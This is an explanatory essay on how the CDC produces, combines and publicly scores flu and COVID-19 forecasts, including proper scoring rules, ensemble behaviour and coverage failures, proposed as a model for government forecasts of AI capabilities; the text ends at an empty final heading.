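# The CDC's outbreak forecasting as a model for government forecasts of AI capabilities

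## Forecasts, scores and the CDC's forecasting centre

Outbreak forecasters estimate how an infectious disease will spread over the coming weeks and give probabilities for their estimates. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, publishes influenza forecasts every week of the flu season. The CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gives a likely range, as of 2 December, of 14,200 to 53,300 flu admissions in the week ending 19 December. That range combines 53 forecasts from 43 groups of modellers. After each season the CDC scores the forecasts, including its own, and publishes the results. Its combined forecast ranked seventh of 39 models in the CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026).

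A government that wanted forecasts of AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems will be able to do, as regular and as openly graded as its flu forecasts would have to build a system to produce them. Whether the flu design would suit AI depends on how its parts work, beginning with the forecast itself.

### How to grade a forecast

A probability forecast gives chances or ranges rather than a single value. The prediction "Hospitals will admit 3,600 COVID-19 patients next week" is almost certain to be wrong, if only by a few patients, and a hospital manager cannot tell from it whether 5,000 would be a surprise. The CDC's mid-October *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) gave a range of 2,500 to 5,800 along with the figure of 3,600.

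Such a range is a prediction interval if it should contain the outcome a stated share of the time. The same October forecast put COVID-19's share of emergency department visits at 0.4%, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.25% to 0.66%. The stated percentage allows a modeller's forecasts to be scored, because about one outcome in twenty should fall outside the 95% intervals over many forecasts. The CDC's headline sentence on flu calls its range "likely" without giving a percentage, so it is easier to read but harder to score.

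The teams submit far more detail than the public sees. According to *Behind the Model*, the CDC's series explaining its methods, COVID-19 forecasts must include at least 23 quantiles. A quantile is the value below which the outcome should fall with a given probability. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles are the ends of a 95% interval. A median and eleven such pairs, which form nested intervals, make up 23 quantiles. Each team submits these for the current week and each of the next three. A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it looks, and accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens.

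Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a forecaster says "70%" on a hundred occasions, the event should happen on about seventy of them. For prediction intervals, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. Good average calibration can also hide errors when accuracy matters most. Schienle (2026), in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*, found that the forecasts were well calibrated overall, but many of the models predicted a winter wave that was too flat and turned too early. For severe infections, they put the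 turning point in late January, but it came in mid-February.

A score therefore has to reward more than calibration, and it has to reward honesty. The Brier score, the usual choice for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A person who answers "50%" to everything gets 0.25 every time.

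The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and announces a probability r. The expected score is 0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r², which simplifies to (r − 0.7)² + 0.21. This is lowest, and therefore best, when r is 0.7. Announcing 90% raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25, and announcing certainty raises it to 0.30. If the score were the plain gap, without the square, the honest forecast would average 0.42 and false certainty only 0.30, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating.

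The Brier score also distinguishes useful forecasts from merely calibrated ones. If seven of ten questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 70% each time is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.21. Another who says 90% on the seven that happen and 20% on the three that do not averages 0.019. The CDC uses the weighted interval score for forecasts given as a median and intervals, and lower is again better.

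A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since 70% may have been the right forecast even if the event didn't happen. Grading forecasters therefore requires many forecasts, and flu forecasting produces them. In the 2025–26 season, teams forecast hospital admissions weekly from late November to late May for 50 states, Washington, D.C., and the nation, which gives well over a thousand pairings of place and week. The results are not independent, because a model that gets a national surge wrong will be wrong in many states at once.

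Scores also need to be compared with a baseline, a simple rule that a useful forecast must beat. For flu admissions, the CDC's baseline carries last week's number forward, which is harder to beat than it looks. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) graded 23 models for the 2021–22 season in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, and only six outperformed the baseline across forecast weeks and locations.

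Because so many individual models do worse than this crude rule, an agency that relies on a single model risks choosing a bad one. The CDC reduces that risk by combining several forecasts into one, called an ensemble. For COVID-19, it uses the median of all eligible submissions, which limits the effect of outliers. If three teams forecast 3,000, 3,600 and 9,000 hospital admissions for next week, the mean is 5,200, which no team predicted, while the median is 3,600.

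Ensembles have a good record. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, reviewed ten seasons of flu forecasts and found that the CDC's ensemble was among the top performers in every season, while no type of model consistently beat the others. Funk (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, used data from a European COVID-19 project and found no particular advantage in admitting only the best models. Adding more models improved the ensemble and made its performance steadier. But in the German results, an ensemble ranked among the best approaches without consistently beating its members. Combining forecasts cancels the errors that differ between models and keeps the ones they share. As the CDC points out, if every team uses data that omit part of the population, the ensemble will have the same gap.

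Teams send their forecasts to a forecast hub, a shared public store that takes forecasts in one format, each with a time stamp, so that they can be combined and scored. The time stamp stops anyone from improving a forecast after the outcome is known.

Forecasts can be graded only after the question is resolved, meaning that the outcome settles it under rules the organisers fixed beforehand. In *What proportions of influenza A subtype sequences will CDC report*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 24 people estimated the mix of flu strains in the 2025–26 season. The question was resolved by the CDC's reported figures, which were 86.62% for the H3N2 strain and 13.37% for H1N1. Open grading of forecasts of flu admissions depends on hospitals being required to report their laboratory-confirmed cases to a CDC database every week, because those reports settle the outcome. The requirement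 lapsed between late April and the end of October 2024, and the CDC leaves those months off its charts. Even with the requirement back in force, fewer than 80% of hospitals in most states had reported for the latest week when the December 2026 forecast came out.

Some statements about the future cannot resolve this way. A scenario projection shows officials what would happen if certain assumptions held, such as a new variant spreading faster, without claiming that they will hold. If the assumptions fail, the outcome does not test the projection.

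An AI capability forecast gives the chance that AI systems will be able to do some specified thing by some date. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, will report before 2028 a model that completes month-long software tasks half the time. This forecast can be resolved as true or false because it specifies the judge, the deadline and the threshold. A forecast that gives a 60% chance that AI will be smarter than people before 2028 can't be resolved, because nobody has said what observation would settle it.

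### The Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics

The CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics (CFA) is the body that most resembles a government forecasting office for epidemics. The agency announced it on 18 August 2021, with initial money from the American Rescue Plan, that year's pandemic relief law. CDC (2021) gave it three functions: to predict, connect (share data among public health bodies) and inform. By the launch on 19 April 2022, "innovate" had replaced "connect". CDC (2022) also promised a programme to help members of the public make their own decisions, "the equivalent of the National Weather Service for infectious diseases".

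The CDC's *Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics* (2023), the functional statement that took effect that February, assigns the centre's tasks to separate divisions. The Predict Division produces forecasts, monitors outbreaks as they happen and helps with tabletop exercises, in which officials practise matching policies and resources to a forecast. The Inform Division shares results with federal, state and local leaders and the public. The Technology and Innovation Division builds the software and oversees research grants. A large part of the centre's remit is therefore to get people to use its forecasts.

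In CDC (2022) slides from October, Dylan George, who had joined CFA as director for operations, noted that weather forecasting took decades to advance and that disease forecasting was still at an early stage. He listed data, computing power and sustained funding among the needs. Data were a problem from the start. Johnson (2022), in *CDC launches new forecasting center for future pandemics*, reported complaints from the centre's leaders that poor data collection had hampered prediction of the pandemic. Caitlin Rivers, its associate director, said that the CDC broadly relied on voluntary reporting and complicated agreements with the states. According to the CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, improving the data is the job of a separate programme, the Data Modernization Initiative, while CFA turns the data into analysis.

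Lauren Ancel Meyers, who leads one of six new flu modelling centres that the CDC supports, remarked in *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC* (Yarbrough, 2026) that people can change the course of an epidemic but not of a storm. Helping people do this is the purpose of the forecast, but it also makes the forecast harder to score. A successful warning can worsen the forecaster's score, because people take precautions and the predicted surge shrinks.

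The CDC began forecasting outbreaks more than eight years before CFA opened, with a competition called the Predict the Influenza Season Challenge for the winter of 2013–14. It has run a challenge, now called FluSight, every season since except 2020–21, when there was too little flu to forecast. The agency's Influenza Division was responsible for the work and, according to an earlier version of the CDC's *About Flu Forecasting*, gave outside teams the data, the targets and the measures of accuracy.

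The COVID-19 Forecast Hub began at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, led by a group that already had CDC funding for influenza work and had collaborated on FluSight since 2016. The hub's *Citing the Forecast Hub* names FluSight as the group's model for the project. From 2020 the university team gathered the forecasts and built the ensemble in collaboration with the CDC, which analysed the result and presented it to the public. The original hub stopped taking submissions on 1 May 2024, and CFA now coordinates the hub. Much of the centre's practice, including the common format, the ensemble and the scoring, therefore comes from flu researchers and their university partners.

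The division of labour still follows that history. The CDC's National Center for Immunization and Respiratory Diseases (NCIRD), which contains the Influenza Division, remains responsible for flu forecasts. According to the CDC's overview of the centre's work, CFA handles COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common winter infection of the lungs and airways, along with most of the longer-range advice. The two centres share one product, the CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024), which uses the average number of people each infectious person infects to estimate whether infections are growing now, but makes no forecast.

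| Product | Who runs it | How far it looks |
|---|---|---|
| FluSight flu forecasts | NCIRD, with outside teams | This week and the next two |
| COVID-19 ensemble forecasts | CFA, with outside teams | This week and the next two, as published |
| RSV ensemble forecasts | CFA | A few weeks |
| Epidemic trends for COVID-19, flu and RSV | CFA and NCIRD | The present |
| Respiratory disease season outlook | CFA | One season |
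| Outbreak scenario assessments | CFA | Weeks to months |

CFA, the national forecasting centre, enters its own flu model in FluSight alongside dozens of others, under the same rules as the universities and independent entrants. In 2025–26 that model covered fewer than 75% of the required forecasts, and the CDC left it out of the season's rankings.

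## FluSight: weekly flu forecasts scored in public since 2013

By the early 2010s many research groups were forecasting flu, but their results were hard to compare because the groups predicted different quantities, measured accuracy in different ways and mostly published months or years after the fact. Rebecca Borchering of the CDC cited these problems in explaining why the agency began its challenge in 2013–14, according to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*.

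FluSight changed its main forecasting target in 2021–22. Until then, teams had forecast the share of outpatient visits that were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. COVID-19 can cause the same symptoms, and the pandemic changed when people went to the doctor, so the CDC switched to hospital admissions of patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. Mathis and colleagues point out that the new figures measured flu itself, but that teams had very little past data to fit their models to.

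### The weekly round

Each round begins on a Wednesday, when the CDC releases the latest count of hospital admissions. On 7 January 2026, for example, the newest count was for the week that ended Saturday 3 January. Under the rules in the CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*, teams had until 11 p.m. Eastern Time that evening to forecast admissions for the week already under way and each of the next three, through 31 January.

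Teams can skip places or weeks. A team that answers the main question in full submits 23 quantiles for each of four weeks in 53 places (the 50 states, Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and the whole country), or 4,876 numbers every Wednesday.

Teams can also choose to forecast the share of emergency department visits due to flu, the week and height of the season's peak, and the chance that admissions will rise, fall or hold steady. The CDC added the emergency department question in October 2025, partly so that it can switch its public messages to emergency visits if the hospital data change or the forecasts of admissions get worse. The organisers also decided beforehand how to handle awkward cases. For example, if two weeks tie for a state's highest count, nobody gets a score for that state's peak week.

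After the deadline the CDC builds its ensemble. For each place, week and quantile, it takes the median of the values from all eligible models, and every model counts equally. In the first two seasons of admissions forecasts, a model was eligible if it arrived on time with all its quantiles and its team had not opted out. Suppose three models forecast next week's admissions in one state:

| | 0.025 quantile | Median | 0.975 quantile |
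|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Model B | 80 | 120 | 170 |
| Model C | 40 | 90 | 300 |
| Ensemble | 60 | 100 | 170 |

Model C's upper limit of 300 does not affect the ensemble. This helps if the model is faulty, but hurts if it is the only one to detect the start of a surge.

The CDC then publishes the result. Its page *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* has a chart for every state, a list of the contributing teams and the numbers to download. The charts cover the current week and the next two but omit the fourth week that teams forecast. The forecasts are scored after the season ends, once the CDC has final counts.

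The round depends on government data. An earlier version of the CDC's rules set the start of the 2025–26 season at 15 October, but the CDC moved it to 19 November, probably because of a government shutdown that autumn. The Flu MetroCast Hub, which collects flu forecasts for metropolitan areas, noted that releases of emergency department data stopped during the shutdown. The CDC published its first forecasts of the season on 12 December, when admissions had been rising for about four weeks. Admissions peaked in the week ending 27 December, so the public had forecasts for only the last two weeks of the rise.

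### When the data change afterwards

Hospitals correct and complete their reports after the first release. If a state first reports 900 admissions and later corrects the figure to 1,000, a model that started from 900 started too low. The correction also changes how earlier forecasts of that week score, because the CDC scores against the final figures. It encourages teams to allow for uncertainty in the early ones.

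Revisions to the hospital admissions data have been modest. Mathis and colleagues found that 94% of updates in 2021–22 changed a state's or territory's weekly count by fewer than 10, and 83% did so the next season. The older data on influenza-like illness were much less stable. The CDC revised the figures for past weeks every week, and *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data* (McAndrew and Reich, 2019) noted that the agency could not establish when a season had started or peaked until midsummer. Models that allowed for revisions typically did better than models that treated the latest figures as final.

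Revisions also make it harder to give better models more weight in an ensemble, because scores for recent forecasts may change with the data. McAndrew and Reich dealt with this by updating the weights every week while pulling them towards equality.

### How the weighted interval score works

The weighted interval score (WIS) grades a median and a set of intervals together. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explained how to apply it to epidemics. It starts from a score for a single interval:

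interval score = width of the interval + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

Here α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval, so it is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval. If the outcome falls inside the interval, the distance is zero and the score is the width.

Suppose a team forecasts a median of 100 admissions, a 50% interval of 80 to 130 and a 95% interval of 50 to 200, and the outcome is 150. The 50% interval is 50 wide and misses the outcome by 20, so its score is 50 + 4 × 20 = 130. The 95% interval is 150 wide and contains the outcome, so its score is 150.

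The WIS combines these with the error of the median. For K intervals, with y as the outcome and m as the median:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × interval score] ÷ (K + ½)

In the example, the median's error of 50 contributes 25, the 50% interval contributes 0.25 × 130 = 32.5, and the 95% interval contributes 0.025 × 150 = 3.75. Dividing the total of 61.25 by 2.5 gives a WIS of 24.5. FluSight does the same calculation with eleven intervals instead of two.

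The score is in the same units as the forecast, here admissions. If the team had claimed certainty by putting all its quantiles at 100, its WIS would have been 50, the distance between forecast and outcome, which is twice the score it got by expressing uncertainty.

However, wide intervals worsen a team's score when the outcome is close to its median. A bolder team might have the same median of 100, but a 50% interval of 95 to 105 and a 95% interval of 85 to 115. If the outcome is exactly 100, the bolder team scores 1.3 and the cautious team 6.5. If the outcome is 150, the bolder team scores 43.3 and the cautious team 24.5, so narrow intervals improve a team's scores overall only if it is usually right.

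The WIS is a proper score, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting the quantiles they believe. Raising the top of a 95% interval by one admission widens the interval, which adds one point to the interval score. It also removes 40 points if the outcome lies above the interval, because 2/α is 40. The change is worth making as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. A forecaster therefore does best by putting the top where they believe the chance of a higher outcome is exactly 2.5%, which is the 0.975 quantile. The same reasoning applies to every other quantile.

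A WIS of 24.5 would be poor in a quiet week in Wyoming but excellent at the peak in Texas, so the CDC reports relative WIS, which is the model's score divided by the baseline's. If the baseline scored 35 on the same forecast, the relative WIS would be 24.5 ÷ 35 = 0.70. The baseline's median is the same at every horizon, and its intervals are based on the size of past week-to-week changes.

Teams could try to improve their averages by skipping the difficult weeks. For the 2021–23 seasons, Mathis and colleagues limited this by comparing each pair of models only on forecasts that both had made, and by ranking only models that had submitted at least 75% of the forecasts. Large states can also dominate the averages, because an ordinary error in California can exceed the entire count in Alaska. The CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* scored the logarithms of the counts, so that forecasting 200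 when the outcome is 100 is penalized about as much as forecasting 2,000 when it is 1,000. The choice of scale made little difference in the two earlier seasons, when the same five models came top either way.

The CDC also reports coverage. In the worked example, the outcome of 150 counts as a hit for the 95% interval and a miss for the 50% interval. Coverage is easy to understand but easy to game. A forecaster could achieve 95% coverage without providing any useful information, by giving absurdly wide intervals 19 times out of 20 and an interval that is sure to miss the other time. This forecaster would score poorly on the WIS, which penalizes wide intervals.

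### The score that rewarded misreporting

The CDC judged the first season's forecasts qualitatively, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz et al., 2019). The agency introduced the logarithmic score in 2014–15 and modified it before the next season. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse scores are more negative.

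The modified "multibin" version also counted the probability on neighbouring outcomes, which for the timing of the peak were the weeks on either side. In an example from *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (Osthus, Gattiker and colleagues, 2017), a forecaster puts probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on weeks 19, 20 and 21, and the peak comes in week 20. The ordinary score is ln(0.3) = −1.20, and the multibin score is ln(0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) = −0.51. Supporters of the multibin score argued that it captured accuracy "of practical significance", and few hospitals would have cared whether a forecast of the peak was a week out.

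But the change made the score improper, so a forecaster could score better by hiding uncertainty that officials need to know about. Bracher (2019) worked out the consequences in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*. Suppose a forecaster thinks the peak is equally likely to fall in week 3, 4 or 5. Reporting that belief gives an expected score of −0.27. Claiming to be certain of week 4 gives a perfect 0 whichever of the three weeks is the peak, because weeks 3 and 5 are next to week 4.

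The best report can even give no chance to the week that the forecaster considers most likely. Suppose the forecaster gives week 4 a one-in-three chance and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 a one-in-six chance each. The best report then gives weeks 3 and 5 a 50% chance each and week 4 none. Its expected score is −0.46, compared with −0.64 for a report of the forecaster's actual beliefs.

The effect also appeared in real forecasts. Bracher took the 2016–17 national forecasts of the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had one of the best records in FluSight, and adjusted them to exploit the flaw. The average score improved on all seven questions. For illness one week ahead, it rose from −0.30 to −0.19, even though the adjusted forecasts had become rows of separate spikes that were useless to a health official.

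Bracher strongly doubted that any team had cheated deliberately. The greater danger was accidental distortion, since modellers commonly tune their methods to get the best score on past seasons, and tuning against an improper score can distort their forecasts.

The CDC used the multibin score through 2018–19 and then returned to the ordinary logarithmic score, with a convention that no score could fall below −10. *Comparison of combination methods to create calibrated ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza* (Wattanachit, Ray and colleagues, 2022) notes that this limit makes the logarithmic score improper too. In practice, the limit matters only for outcomes that a forecaster gives less than about a 1 in 22,000 chance. The CDC began using the WIS in 2021–22, when FluSight started forecasting hospital admissions.

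FluSight had graded several seasons with a faulty score. A researcher at the University of Zurich was able to demonstrate the fault on real forecasts because they were in a public archive. If an agency published only its rankings of AI forecasts, outside researchers couldn't check its scoring in this way.

Choosing among proper scores still requires judging which errors matter. Bracher and colleagues compared two forecasts of hospital beds, with averages of 60 and 80, for a day when the number was 190. The lower forecast does better on the logarithmic score, because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The higher forecast does better on the WIS, because its quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital that had planned for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the higher forecast and 118 under the lower. The WIS seems the better guide for that purpose, though someone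 mainly worried about forecasts that give disasters almost no probability might prefer the logarithmic score.

### The record

Early FluSight models forecast poorly beyond the next week or two. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) reports that nine models beat the historical average when forecasting national illness one week ahead that season. Only three did so four weeks ahead, and only one did so when predicting the week the season began.

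Results have been better but uneven since FluSight switched to forecasting hospital admissions. Five of the 21 models submitted by teams beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 11 of 16 did in 2022–23. The CDC's own ensemble also beat it in both seasons. In 2023–24 the baseline beat only nine of the submitted models.

For 2025–26, 34 teams sent in 53 models and the CDC ranked 39. Twelve of them, including the ensemble, beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. Some of the other 27 may still have beaten it on average.

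The ensemble has done well in every season without winning any of these:

| Season | Leading model | Place of the CDC's ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | CMU-TimeSeries | 2nd |
| 2022–23 | MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 5th |
| 2023–24 | UMass-flusion | 2nd |
| 2024–25 | PSI-PROF | 3rd or lower |
| 2025–26 | Google's science AI model | 7th |

The 2024–25 entry comes from *season summary 2025*, a review by Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon University group behind CMU-TimeSeries. The review uses average WIS rather than the CDC's relative score. The source for the 2025–26 winner is *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026), Google's announcement of the CDC's results.

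Google's win does not settle which kind of model is best. Over ten seasons, Hines and colleagues found that statistical models generally forecast influenza-like illness better than machine learning models or mechanistic models, which simulate how infection spreads. They found no consistent difference in the more recent seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions. Experience seems to help more reliably than any type of model. Accuracy rose with the number of years a team had taken part, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. McGowan and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2015–16, when returning teams' models were more accurate on average than newcomers'. Some of this may be selection, since teams that do badly have less reason to come back.

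Coverage has been the ensemble's weaker side. Mathis and colleagues reported these figures for its 95% intervals:

| Season | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 89% | 86% | 85% | 83% |
| 2022–23 | 86% | 82% | 79% | 78% |

All eight numbers should be 95%. In 2022–23, outcomes fell outside the four-week-ahead interval more than four times as often as they should have. The 50% intervals were much more accurate, covering 48% and 56% of outcomes in the two seasons, so the ensemble mainly underestimated the chance of extreme outcomes. Almost every individual model had the same fault. In 2023–24 the ensemble's 95% coverage rose above 90%, but Delphi found the following season that most models' outer quantiles were again too close together. Europe's equivalent project also had somewhat narrow intervals, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast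 ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026).

The way the CDC combines forecasts may help make the combined intervals too narrow. If one model has a 95% interval of 90 to 110 and another has 190 to 210, the medians of their quantiles give an interval of 140 to 160, which is as narrow as either and lies entirely outside both. Averaging the probabilities instead would keep both possibilities and give an interval of roughly 90 to 210, but this method tends to make forecasts too wide. Wattanachit and colleagues cite a mathematical result that this can happen even when every model is well calibrated. They corrected for it and got better scores in three past flu seasons.

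### Why commit to the ensemble in advance

The CDC has to choose its official forecast before it knows which model will be most accurate, and the previous season's scores may not identify that model. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, the best model of 2022–23, had a relative WIS of 1.02 the year before, slightly worse than carrying last week's number forward, so anyone choosing by that score would have passed over it.

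Past results are still some guide to future accuracy, though. The same team had the best overall record in every season from 2014–15 to 2017–18, according to Lutz and colleagues. CMU-TimeSeries beat the ensemble in both 2021–22 and 2022–23. An official who adopted it after its first win would have had forecasts with a relative WIS of 0.67 the next season, compared with 0.77 for the ensemble. By 2024–25 its advantage had almost disappeared, with an average WIS of 139.7 against the ensemble's 140.8. Delphi also calls the version it submits "a moving target" that has changed a number of times, so an agency that picked a model by name would be trusting the team's future decisions as well as its past accuracy.

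The better argument for the ensemble is that it rarely fails badly in any one place. In 2022–23 its relative WIS ranged from 0.63 in its best jurisdiction to 1.00 in its worst. Across all models, the range was from 0.32 to 12.35, an error more than twelve times the baseline's. The CDC publishes forecasts for every state, so a model that comes first on average but is badly wrong for one state would be a poor choice. The ensemble's advantage here has shrunk, since 11 other models also beat the baseline everywhere in 2025–26, though nobody could have known in November which models those would be.

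The CDC can commit to a method in advance and still give some models more weight than others. In 2017–18 a group of FluSight teams combined 21 models, weighting them by their accuracy in earlier seasons. Reich and colleagues (2019) reported in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* that the weighted ensemble came second in the challenge and beat the CDC's simple average. McAndrew and Reich's weekly weights also did better than equal ones. But choosing weights requires a track record, and the models had none after the switch to hospital admissions in 2021–22. That reason for equal weights has weakened after several more seasons. Equal weights are still practical because teams can join or leave without anyone having to reassess how much each model should count.

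### Turning points

The ensemble is least reliable when admissions change direction or speed. In 2025–26, weekly admissions peaked above 40,000, and the CDC reported that both the 50% and 95% intervals of its national forecasts missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. In 2023–24, the 50% interval missed the November rise and the January decline, and coverage was lowest in the week of the peak.

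The worst case on record is the 2022–23 season, when flu came early and rose steeply. The 95% intervals for one-week-ahead forecasts contained the outcome 86% of the time on average over the season, but in one week of late November they did so in only 29% of the states and territories. For four-week-ahead forecasts, the average was 78% and the worst week's figure was 15%. Hospitals most needed a warning in those worst weeks.

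Peaks are hard to forecast partly because models learn from recent counts, which are still rising just before a peak. If every model misses the peak, combining them cannot help. But the ensemble can also miss a peak that all its members predict. Suppose three models each forecast 1,000 admissions in the peak week and 500 in the other weeks, but disagree about whether the peak will come in week 1, 2 or 3. In each week, two models forecast 500 and one forecasts 1,000, so the median is always 500. Each median is a fair summary of that week's forecasts, but together they describe a flat season that none of the models predicted. Mathis and colleagues observed that most ensembles forecast too little activity during steep rises and too much during steep falls, especially when the timing of the peak is uncertain.

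One remedy is to collect forecasts that link each week to the next. In 2025–26 the CDC let teams submit 100 sample trajectories for each place, each showing a possible course of admissions over four weeks. In the example above, every trajectory would contain a peak, and an official could see that the models differed only in its date.

Since 2022–23 the CDC has also let teams make a simpler forecast, giving the probabilities that admissions will increase, decrease or stay stable, because a forecaster may see a surge coming without knowing its size. This forecast is still optional, and the CDC gives it a lower priority than the forecasts of admissions and emergency visits.

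Human judgement may also help, though the evidence is weak. LUcompUncertLab-humanjudgment was the only model whose 95% intervals kept their coverage above 80% while admissions climbed and peaked between October 2022 and January 2023. But it submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the season's rankings, and a model can achieve good coverage just by using wide intervals.

Mathis and colleagues suggested giving extra weight to the models that do best in each phase of an epidemic. Some models do outperform the ensemble during periods of rapid change, but forecasters have so far found it difficult to predict when those periods will begin or which models will do well in them.

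## The COVID-19 Forecast Hub and the withdrawal of case forecasts

In spring 2020, forecasters had to apply what they had learned from flu to a disease with no past seasons. The CDC and its flu partners at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in early April. By the end of that month, four models were forecasting weekly deaths. In 2021, an average of about 41 models did so each week.

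The hub asked for unconditional forecasts, which should allow for every way that policy and behaviour might change, but most models assumed a particular course for both. The university team averaged the forecasts at first, then switched to the median in late July 2020.

The CDC put the ensemble on its website and added case forecasts on 6 August 2020. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020), a page from that December, forecast 1.2 to 2.3 million new cases for the week ending 9 January. It also forecast that cases would probably rise in seven states and territories and fall in nine. Government situation reports used the case forecasts, and some researchers recommended them to people weighing their own risks.

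### Deaths

Deaths were the easiest of the hub's targets to predict. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray et al., 2022) graded 28 models on forecasts from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The ensemble had the best relative WIS, 0.61, followed by two models at 0.63 and 0.64. Eighteen of the 28, including the ensemble, beat the baseline.

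The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, and its 50% intervals contained 53%. No other model came within five percentage points of the intended coverage for both intervals. The ensemble was also the only model to rank in the top half on more than three-quarters of its forecasts, although it produced the single best forecast less often than any other model.

Forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts for one week ahead, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead had roughly three to four times as much. The baseline got worse even faster, with its average WIS rising from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four, so 11 models beat it at one week and 19 beat it at four weeks.

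Coverage declined less than accuracy as forecasts looked further ahead. For most models it changed little between one and four weeks, and the ensemble's 95% intervals still contained 88% of observed death counts at four weeks, according to Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), a group that included the hub's leaders. During steep waves in North Dakota and Florida, however, those intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. As in flu forecasting, the models predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling.

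### Cases

The case forecasts were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million of them, most for individual counties. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline in forecasts for states and territories, and 11 did so for the whole country. The ensemble beat the baseline at both levels and at least matched it in every state.

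Those are averages over 17 months. Reich and colleagues found several weeks in which an official would have done better to assume that cases would stay level, especially at longer horizons and during the Delta wave in summer 2021.

The ensemble's intervals were a more serious problem. Up to September 2021, its 95% intervals for cases three and four weeks ahead contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, even the one-week-ahead intervals missed the outcome in more than half of the states and territories. Coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta variant spread, and once more with Omicron in December 2021. The last forecasts the CDC posted that month had the worst WIS on record, and in most places the reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

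The forecasts also tended to predict surges too late. Lopez and colleagues found that forecasts giving at least a 75% chance of an increase were most common for weeks when cases were at their peak, and less common for weeks when cases were climbing.

One model, LNQ-ens1, did better than the hub's ensemble on most measures. Its 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes for counties, states and the nation. But its team stopped submitting in early June 2021, so the hub has no forecasts from it for the Delta and Omicron waves, and the CDC could not have used it in either. The team also chose the model's weights by hand every week. Lopez and colleagues could not determine whether the weights, the data or one of the component models explained its success.

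### Why cases were harder to predict

Many of the people who will die of COVID-19 in three weeks have already tested positive, so a modeller can use today's cases to forecast deaths. Twenty-four of the 28 models of deaths did this. Cases were themselves among the first signs of a change in transmission, so modellers had no equally clear signal for forecasting them. Hospital admissions come between cases and deaths. French forecasts of admissions, which also used local case counts, did well, but the US ensemble's forecasts of admissions became unreliable after about two weeks.

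Adding data from internet searches, medical claims and online surveys improved case forecasts modestly, but less than modellers had hoped. According to Reich and colleagues, the gains were largest when cases were stable and often disappeared when cases rose quickly.

The number of reported cases also depends on who gets tested. During the pandemic, laboratory capacity changed, more people tested themselves at home, and states used different definitions of a case, all of which made case counts a less consistent target. Still, errors in the data do not seem to explain the poor scores. Lopez and colleagues found much the same results when they excluded the weeks that states had later revised, and then the weeks with abnormal counts.

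Behaviour probably mattered as well, since people mix less when they are alarmed. Only three of the 26 case models assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

Officials could therefore trust death forecasts most, but these were the least useful for acting early because most of the infections that led to those deaths had already happened. Reliable case forecasts would have given officials more time to respond, but nobody could produce them when they were needed.

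### How the forecasts were withdrawn

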